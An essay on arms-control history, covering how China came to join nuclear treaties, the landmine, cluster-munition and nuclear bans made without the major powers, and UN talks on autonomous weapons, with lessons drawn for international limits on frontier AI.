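The argument that led to the 1972 treaty may not apply to AI either. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, so both superpowers could feel safe at roughly equal strength. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops bringing an advantage. Each side will have a stronger reason to keep racing than Brezhnev had to keep building missile defences, unless scientists can show governments that such a point exists or that racing further would endanger the winner too.

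## How China came to join nuclear treaties it had first rejected

The Soviet Union signed its main arms-control treaties as a rough equal of the United States. China was far behind both in 1963, when it denounced the first nuclear test ban as a trick to keep China weak. China later joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT).

| Treaty | What it forbids | China's position at the time | What China did |
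|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | About a year from its first test, above ground | Denounced it and never joined |
| NPT (1968) | Helping more countries to get nuclear weapons | A nuclear power, with a right under the treaty to keep its weapons | Criticised it for years, then joined in 1992 |
| CTBT (1996) | All nuclear explosions | Had just finished a series of tests | Signed in 1996 but has not ratified |

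### The "big fraud" of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the 1963 treaty, which still allowed underground tests. On 31 July, China proposed instead that all nuclear weapons be completely destroyed and that heads of government hold a conference to discuss this, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. After its first nuclear test in October 1964, the Chinese Government (1964) said it had long regarded the treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" that protected the three powers' monopoly.

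Zhu Guangya, the physicist who organised the Chinese bomb project, wrote a report at Premier Zhou Enlai's request titled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam" (Wang 2019, *Controlled Exchanges*). Zhu reasoned that the two superpowers had already carried out nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground. China still needed to test in the open air, so he concluded that the test-ban treaty's main purpose was to stop China.

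In August 1963 the State Department rejected China's charge that Washington and Moscow were colluding to keep it from getting the bomb, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. But the charge had some basis, since Wang notes that President Kennedy hoped the 1963 treaty would somehow prevent China from becoming a nuclear power. The treaty nonetheless greatly reduced radioactive fallout. The Global Times made much the same charge about Dario Amodei's essay in September 2026. That charge also had some basis, since Amodei openly wants to keep advanced chips from China.

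China's own proposals were open to suspicion too. In *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, Sinha (1964) told the Indian government that Beijing had been calling for nuclear-free zones in Asia since 1958 without ever promising to give up its own bomb. Sinha thought China demanded total disarmament because the others would refuse, which would justify its own programme. This was a hostile reading, since India had lost a border war to China in 1962, but Sinha could quote Foreign Minister Chen Yi, who told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power".

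### How China trained arms-control experts

China joined the Conference on Disarmament, the main negotiating forum in Geneva, in 1980 and needed people who understood disarmament. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, found that the Foreign Ministry started with a disarmament division of about five officials in 1982. By 1997 it had a full department of about 40, and a few years later China had hundreds of specialists in government, the armed forces, weapons institutes and universities.

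Contact with foreign scientists had begun much earlier but had little visible effect. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan went to several Pugwash conferences, including the one in Moscow in 1960, but China still denounced the test ban in 1963. Wang suggests that Zhou was the public face of Chinese interest in arms control, while Zhu Guangya's colleagues inside the weapons programme had the influence.

The American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky met those insiders in May 1988, when he was in Beijing to advise on a particle collider. He also chaired the arms-control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. About 30 Chinese scientists and analysts, many from the weapons programme, came to hear him. They first asked who funded his committee, and he said private foundations and general funds.

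Zhu stayed away from that meeting. T. D. Lee, a Chinese-American Nobel laureate and an old friend of Zhu's, arranged for him to have lunch with Panofsky the next day, and Zhu promised to do his best. He then had to get permission from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. During the first formal talks that October, the Chinese scientists reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested what to ask and what opinions to express.

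Panofsky made this progress partly because he had earned China's trust by spending years helping it build something it wanted. Foreign AI safety researchers who bring only warnings will find it harder to win the same trust than those who can also help a Chinese laboratory test its models.

In 1991 Zhu became chairman of a new Chinese group that would continue the talks. All its members were government employees, and he declined to seek money from foreign foundations, though other Chinese experts accepted it. Medeiros credits foundation grants with helping officials and scholars formalise their research.

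Training expanded at the same time. In 1990 two nuclear weapons institutes began to offer master's and doctoral degrees in the physics of arms control. In 1991 two professors at Fudan University in Shanghai founded the first programme outside the government. Many graduates of the university's international politics course later joined the Foreign Ministry. A seminar held in Beijing every two years grew from 58 Chinese and eight foreign participants in 1988 to 97 Chinese and 50 foreign participants by 2000.

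These activities cost little compared with today's AI safety grants. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million over 15 years, or roughly $330,000 a year, on a later series of unofficial nuclear talks, according to CGSR, a research centre at America's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The agency stopped funding the talks in 2019 because fewer Chinese participants were attending and Beijing would not agree to official talks. The academies' dialogue has lasted longer, and the National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* still lists it as in progress.

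Medeiros thinks international negotiations did far more than American contacts to create China's arms-control profession, because they forced ministries to find people who could answer technical proposals. Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence in space had a similar effect, leading Chinese institutions to hold their first large arms-control conference in 1986, with more than 50 scholars. If AI follows this pattern, regular government talks will do more than foreign grants for Chinese AI safety experts, because officials will need their advice.

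Cooperation also exposed the participants to accusations. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on ways to protect nuclear material from theft. The programme ended in 1999, amid accusations that China had stolen American nuclear secrets. In 2017 the Chinese government still wanted an apology before it would cooperate more widely. Joint work on verifying AI agreements could end the same way, since it would bring Chinese experts close to technology that the United States is trying to protect.

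### Whether officials changed their minds

In *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston thought adaptation explained more of China's record than learning did. Officials learn when they change their beliefs about what makes their country safe, and adapt when they keep those beliefs but change their behaviour in response to new rewards and penalties. A government that has only adapted may therefore go back to its old behaviour once the pressure stops.

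The timing of China's nuclear tests supports him. In the mid-1980s Zhu and his colleagues expected the United States to push for a complete test ban, because American warhead designs had almost reached their theoretical limit. In 1986 they persuaded their government to speed up underground testing. When the United States proposed the ban in 1992, they won approval for a second accelerated series. The tests helped China perfect a neutron bomb and make its warheads smaller. On 29 July 1996, hours after its last test, China announced a moratorium, and that September it signed the CTBT.

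Zhu's statements are mixed evidence that his beliefs changed. At a meeting with the American scientists in California in 1991, he said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. A year later he argued for more tests. He may have sincerely believed that China needed only a few weapons but had to be sure they worked. His 1991 remark is also weak evidence of a new belief, because China had promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

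By then China was under strong foreign pressure to stop testing, and Gill and Medeiros describe its isolation in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. The other four recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the end of January 1996. Japan had frozen its grants to China in protest, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had complained about possible contamination from the Chinese test site. When China announced its testing moratorium, it said it was partly responding to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

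Johnston returned to the test ban in *Social States* (2008) and argued that Chinese leaders signed mainly to protect their country's image, since nobody had offered them a large reward or threatened serious sanctions. Japan's aid freeze complicates this argument but does not refute it, because Japan did not freeze its much larger programme of cheap loans.

China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so signing the test ban preserved the American lead in test data. Gill and Medeiros report that Chinese military scientists had deep reservations. A government that cared only about its weapons would probably have kept testing, so China's leaders seem to have cared about their reputation too. That concern is still a form of adaptation, because leaders can worry about looking irresponsible without changing their view of what makes China safe.

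China long insisted on its right to carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers once hoped to use for large excavations, but eventually gave up the demand. This may have been a case of learning. Panofsky's committee had told Chinese scientists how badly American and Soviet attempts had gone, and Panofsky thought the discussions had probably helped. The Chinese physicist He Zuoxiu, who took part, said he had changed his own mind because he realised the pollution would be unacceptable, not because of Panofsky's arguments. Without access to Chinese archives, historians cannot tell whether either man's opinion affected the decision.

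China's arms exports are a better test of its promises, because worsening relations with Washington in the late 1990s gave Beijing a reason to abandon them. China had once directly helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Even after China joined the NPT, a Chinese seller supplied ring magnets, which can be used in uranium enrichment, to a Pakistani plant that international inspectors could not visit. But Medeiros found that by the early 2000s, China's nuclear exports were few and under international safeguards.

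China began to retreat from its promises to limit missile exports when the United States moved ahead with missile defence, possibly to show disapproval or put pressure on Washington. Officials who believed that missile sales endangered China would have been less willing to use them this way. China's restraint on nuclear exports continued through the dispute, so it looks more like the result of learning, although American pressure may also have helped to maintain it.

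None of the three treaties limits how many warheads China may have, and China's conditions for negotiating such limits became stricter. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining talks on reductions once the superpowers had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988, when the superpowers were discussing deep cuts, China wanted "drastic" or "substantial" reductions first. Yet in October of that year, Chinese participants privately told Panofsky's delegation that their government's conditions had softened. The superpowers later cut far more than half of their warheads, while China's arsenal grew. Foreign scientists who hear similar private hints about an AI slowdown should be cautious about reporting them as a change of policy.

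### American climate money in China

Climate policy is a more recent case in which foreign experts and donors worked with the Chinese government. Energy Foundation China is based in San Francisco, with an office in Beijing. It grew out of a programme that large American foundations began funding in 1999. It has funded more than 4,000 projects over 25 years, at a total cost of more than $500 million, according to its website as cited in The Daily Signal's *Are China-Linked Organizations Affecting US Environmental Policies?* That total averages about $125,000 per project and is about 100 times what the Pentagon agency spent on nuclear talks.

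Beijing probably accepted the foundation because it served goals the government already had. More efficient cars and factories reduce oil imports and air pollution, and Chinese companies earn money by selling solar panels and electric vehicles. The foundation also accepted official supervision. Its head is a former official of a Chinese state climate centre, according to OPB's *Ted Cruz claims without evidence that China is funding U.S. climate lawsuits* (2025), and the government's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, oversees its work.

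American critics now cite the same arrangements as evidence that Energy Foundation China serves the Communist Party. *Who Is Energy Foundation China?* (2025), by the American advocacy group State Armor, lists the foundation's official supervision and its agreements with Chinese bodies. On 25 June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Enter the Dragon", where senators clashed over the charge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Alleges Alliance Between China, U.S. Climate Groups Undermines American Energy* (2025). Cruz called the foundation "one of the primary vehicles" for an alliance between the party, left-wing billionaires and environmental groups. He said its money went to "aggressive litigation outfits" such as the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had put seismometers beside the Soviet test site in 1986.

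Fox News counted $3.8 million that the foundation had given to American climate organisations, and the chairs of three House committees opened an inquiry. The sum is less than 1% of what the foundation says it has spent in total. It does not show what the grants were for, since an American organisation can use a grant for work in China, where the Natural Resources Defense Council has long had an office. OPB reported that Cruz had no evidence for his claim that China was funding climate lawsuits.

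In December 2025 a group of state attorneys general asked the Justice Department to investigate the foundation as a possible unregistered foreign agent. In their letter, published by the Montana Department of Justice (2025), they emphasised the planning agency's supervision and the background of the foundation's leaders. But Chinese law requires any foreign nonprofit with an office in the country to have an official sponsor, so supervision alone does not show that Beijing chose the American grants.

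A donor who wanted to set up a similar foundation for AI safety in China would face the same problem. The foundation would need an official sponsor and probably a director whom Beijing trusted, and American politicians could cite both as signs of Chinese control. It could reduce that risk by making no grants in the United States. The climate case also suggests that Beijing would be more likely to approve projects that help Chinese companies sell their products. Better safety tests would help them sell AI models, much as efficiency standards helped them sell cars, but research on how to slow AI development would offer no such benefit.

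### Why China may resist limits on AI for longer

China's position in AI is closer to where it stood in 1963, when it rejected the Partial Test Ban Treaty, than in 1996, when it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT). By 1996 it had tested warheads that could deter an attack, so it could stop testing without losing its main protection. In AI it is still trying to catch up, and it has no comparable point at which it could safely stop. The nuclear record suggests that Beijing will become more open to limits once it has caught up, or once it believes its models are good enough.

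Chinese weapons scientists saw a test ban coming years in advance and sped up their tests to finish their work before it. An AI slowdown with a distant start date would likewise give laboratories in both countries a reason to train their largest models before it began. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by applying the limits soon after an agreement, though that would leave less time to set up inspections.

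China was also the last nuclear power still testing when it announced its moratorium in 1996, and the developing countries whose support it valued wanted it to stop. Neither condition holds for AI. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and many poorer countries worry more about being left without AI than about its pace. If American laboratories stopped first and developing countries asked China to follow, China would face pressure similar to what it faced in 1996.

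China joined the NPT 29 years after it denounced the first test ban, and spent much of the final decade training specialists. China already has AI scientists who know the foreign arguments and advise officials, so that training need not take as long for AI. These scientists would still have to persuade their leaders to accept a limit while China was still behind, which Zhu and his colleagues never had to do.

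## Weapons bans that the major powers stayed out of

China stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 partly because countries without them objected. Since then, such countries have banned several weapons by treaty without waiting for the major powers. In this approach, which diplomats call humanitarian disarmament, smaller states and NGOs seek to ban a weapon because of the harm it does to people. They hope the ban will become a norm that restrains even the states that refuse to sign. The model is the 1997 landmine treaty, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots has spent 13 years seeking a similar treaty for autonomous weapons.

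### How campaigners won a ban on landmines

Human Rights Watch and five other NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Several of them cleared mines or treated the injured, so they could tell diplomats from experience what a mine does to a farmer or a child years after a war ends.

Governments first took up the issue in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In May 1996 they agreed to tighten the rules on mines but not to ban them.

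Canada then moved the negotiations to a forum without a veto. In October 1996 it invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft, and sympathetic governments helped pay for delegates from poorer countries. Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo, where delegates could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and gave up when the others refused. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), but the United States, Russia and China did not sign.

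Moving the negotiations out of the CCW made a complete ban on mines possible, because states that wanted exceptions could no longer block it, but those states could stay out of the ban and keep their mines.

### What the landmine treaty changed

The clearest effect is on stockpiles. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiled landmines, more than 55 million in total, and 32 have cleared all their known minefields, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

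More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, lists 15 countries outside the treaty that still make them or reserve the right to, up from 12 a year earlier. Only five of the 15 appear to be making them now: India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea.

Open trade in mines had largely stopped by the late 1990s. The treaty was only part of the reason, since the United States had suspended its exports in 1992, five years before any country signed. In late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, which appears to have ended the suspension.

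Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013 but rose to 6,929 in 2025, the highest figure since 2020. Half of the people killed or injured in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. The total is a poor measure of the treaty's effect because it includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover, and from improvised mines laid by armed groups, which cannot join it. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines are a better measure, and they tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540.

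Some countries that stayed out of the mine ban changed their behaviour anyway. China said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million mines, while outsiders had once estimated 110 million. China would have scrapped some expired mines in any case, but it did not replace them on a similar scale. Researchers know of only one American use of antipersonnel mines between the 1991 Gulf War and 2025, a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States also became one of the largest donors to mine clearance.

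In 2025, the Trump administration reversed earlier American limits on mine use, and the latest Landmine Monitor reports that American forces are suspected of scattering antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The treaty does not ban antivehicle mines, but the suspected system, Gator, usually scatters antipersonnel mines with them.

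### The bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, some of which fail to explode and then act like mines. After CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, Norway started separate talks that produced a ban in 2008. To win over NATO members, the negotiators let a country's forces fight alongside allies that still use the weapon. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out. The last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016 as orders fell, but the US government sent old ones from its stockpile to Ukraine in 2023.

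The campaign against nuclear weapons used the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations and no state has a veto. Those negotiations produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, which took effect in 2021. By October 2025 it had 74 parties, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined. Most NATO members also rejected it, because they rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. Supporters wanted the treaty to make the weapons less respectable and discourage banks from financing their manufacturers. They never expected the nuclear powers to sign soon.

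### The countries that left

Russia's invasion of Ukraine put these bans under much greater strain. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. In December Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia became the first countries to leave the landmine treaty, and Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February.

All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus. Russia never joined the treaty, so Polish politicians argued that it restricted only one side. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a member of parliament, said any war would bring mines to Polish soil, and the only question was whether they would be Russian or "also our own", according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. Poland had finished destroying its stockpile in 2016. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports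 that Poland now plans to buy almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Poland says it will lay its mines on its borders only if a Russian attack looks likely.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Withdrawal takes six months, and a country at war at the end of that period remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced instead that it was suspending the treaty. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this, but Ukraine has continued to make and use antipersonnel mines.

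Norway stayed in the mine ban treaty despite bordering Russia, though its border is much shorter than Finland's. Lebanon joined during a conflict. A threat makes a country more likely to leave, but governments also weigh the harm that mines do and, in Norway's case, a long history of campaigning against them.

### Stop Killer Robots

A group of NGOs formed Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, after Human Rights Watch took up the issue, and launched it in London the following April. It now has more than 250 member organisations in over 70 countries. Some of its leaders had worked on the landmine ban. Private foundations and governments that favour a treaty have helped fund Stop Killer Robots, much as sympathetic governments helped fund the landmine campaign.

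Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. It would restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles could remain legal, with limits on where and for how long it operates, but a drone that searched a town for anyone who looked like a soldier would be banned.

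Mines are easier to ban than autonomous weapons because everyone can recognise one. Whether a drone is autonomous may depend only on its software, which an army could update. Mines also have few civilian uses, while the software that helps a drone recognise a person has many.

CCW members approved informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2013, and a formal group of government experts replaced those meetings in 2017. In 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to the group's agenda and forced a session to start informally. In 2023, CCW members asked the group to agree on the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, but they did not decide whether the agreement would be binding.

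Support for negotiations grew as the deadline approached. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to begin, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The number passed 70 at the group's session in March 2026, when several African states joined, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF (2026). By August, 66 of these states were CCW members, just over half of the convention's 128.

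The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That is the CCW's entire membership, so the figure probably means that no member objected, not that all 128 actively supported the text. States found it easier to agree because the text left open whether any rules would be binding.

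### What the major powers want

Russia opposes a new treaty. It argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, that states have not agreed on a definition of them, and that any talks belong in the CCW, where it has a veto. It also has a military reason, which it mentions less often. Its war in Ukraine depends heavily on drones, and an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that chooses its own target does not need that link, so both Russia and Ukraine have an incentive to use such drones.

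The United States also says that existing law is enough, and argues that autonomy could spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding where and when to activate the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each strike. The Biden administration preferred voluntary principles to a treaty but voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The Trump administration voted against the 2025 resolution.

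India considers a binding treaty premature. It worries that new rules could widen the technological gap between rich and poor countries, and it has tense borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours. It voted against the Assembly's 2023 resolution, arguing that the subject belonged in the CCW. In 2025 it neither voted against nor abstained.

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. But its definition is very narrow. In a paper for the expert group that year, it listed five features of such weapons:

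- They are lethal.
- They operate without human control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and injure regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

Few armies would want a weapon with all five features on China's list, because nobody could recall it and it might attack its own side. If a ban covers only weapons with all five, a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off-switch, and China could support it without giving up anything it plans to build. In 2022 China proposed separating unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which resembles the campaign's approach, but the unacceptable category was still close to its earlier list.

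China's definition describes a system that nobody can stop and that develops unexpected abilities, which is close to what campaigners mean by loss of control. It may therefore be a better starting point for a rule on runaway AI than for one on the drones that armies are buying now.

### The votes at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but the votes on them record each government's position. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the results of the votes on 1 December 2025.

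| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | States that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
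| Landmine treaty | 159 | 1 | 19 | Russia |

China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, as did Poland, which was about to leave the landmine treaty. The third resolution demanded human control over the command of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of those weapons but voted against the resolution, which shows that governments can accept an idea and still object to the General Assembly dictating it to them.

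Support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons has stopped growing. The Assembly passed the first in 2023 with 152 votes in favour (Human Rights Watch, 2024), the second with 166 and the third with 164. In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest in committee. The most important change, which these totals don't show, is that the United States moved from voting for the resolutions to voting against them.

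### The review conference of November 2026

CCW members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on new rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of the year.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker decision. Experts will spend two years working out an agreement and may recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

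Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, offered a different explanation: "Diplomats are very slow." The conference did not vote, so there is no official list of opponents, but the campaigners' claim is consistent with how both governments voted in the General Assembly.

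Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW, as the landmine campaign did. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, or a friendly government could host them. Austria has come closest to taking Canada's role, and hosted a large conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024. But most governments have preferred to keep the countries that make these weapons in the talks. The experts' text gives them some reason to continue, since Russia and the United States did not block it. But the talks may last until armies depend on the weapons, which would make a ban much harder to win.

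### Whether a ban restrains states that never sign it

The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) that treaties such as the landmine ban can change the behaviour of states that reject them. Allies that have signed may refuse to help with operations that use the banned weapon, banks may stop lending to its manufacturers, and officials may have to publicly defend practices that used to be routine. American policy on mines before 2024 supports the argument. The United States kept its right to use them but hardly did so for three decades, and successive presidents had to explain why it had not joined the treaty.

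Sceptics reply that states mostly sign treaties that require little change in their behaviour, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). If a country signs a ban on a weapon it does not need, its compliance is weak evidence that the treaty constrained it. American restraint on landmines is open to the same objection, because the United States fought most of its recent wars far from home with overwhelming air power and had little use for minefields.

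Events since 2022 strengthen the sceptics' case. The United States sent mines and cluster munitions to Ukraine when it thought they would help, and five countries left the landmine treaty when they feared an invasion. In each case, governments set the norm aside when following it became a greater military disadvantage.

But many parties to the treaty had fought wars with mines, including Cambodia and Angola, so sceptics go too far if they claim that it binds only countries that were never a danger. Governments also destroyed millions of mines that they could otherwise have used or sold. Poland must now rebuild the stockpile it gave up, which costs money and gives its opponents time to object. Some of the ban's benefits also do not depend on Russia. A minefield harms the people who live near it, so clearing one in Mozambique means that fewer people there lose their legs.

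Frontier AI is different in this respect. Suppose that only two countries can build a dangerous system, and that each has a 5% chance of losing control of one in a given year. The numbers are invented. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

The chance is still 9.75% if 160 other countries renounce such systems, because none of them was going to build one. It falls to 5% if one of the two developers joins them. A loss of control could also harm people everywhere, so a country could not protect its citizens simply by signing.

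The nuclear ban is therefore a closer parallel for frontier AI than the landmine treaty, and the sceptics' answer mostly applies to AI too. A ban without the United States and China would leave out the countries whose laboratories create most of the danger. Both countries also expect far greater military and economic benefits from AI than they gave up by using fewer mines, so concern for their reputation is less likely to restrain them.

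Autonomous weapons are closer to mines. Many countries can already build simple ones, and the UN human rights office has warned that unless states ban those that target people, armed groups and criminals may obtain them. A treaty without the major powers could still keep such weapons out of many arsenals and make them harder to buy, but it would do much less to protect soldiers or civilians in a war with Russia.

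Countries outside the AI race also have leverage that most supporters of the landmine ban lacked. The Netherlands makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Using this leverage would be risky, since Taiwan depends on American protection and Dutch companies want to keep their customers. But if Taiwan and the European Union acted together, they could make safety testing a condition of buying chips or reaching European customers. That would put far more pressure on the leading laboratories than if these countries promised not to build systems they could not build anyway.
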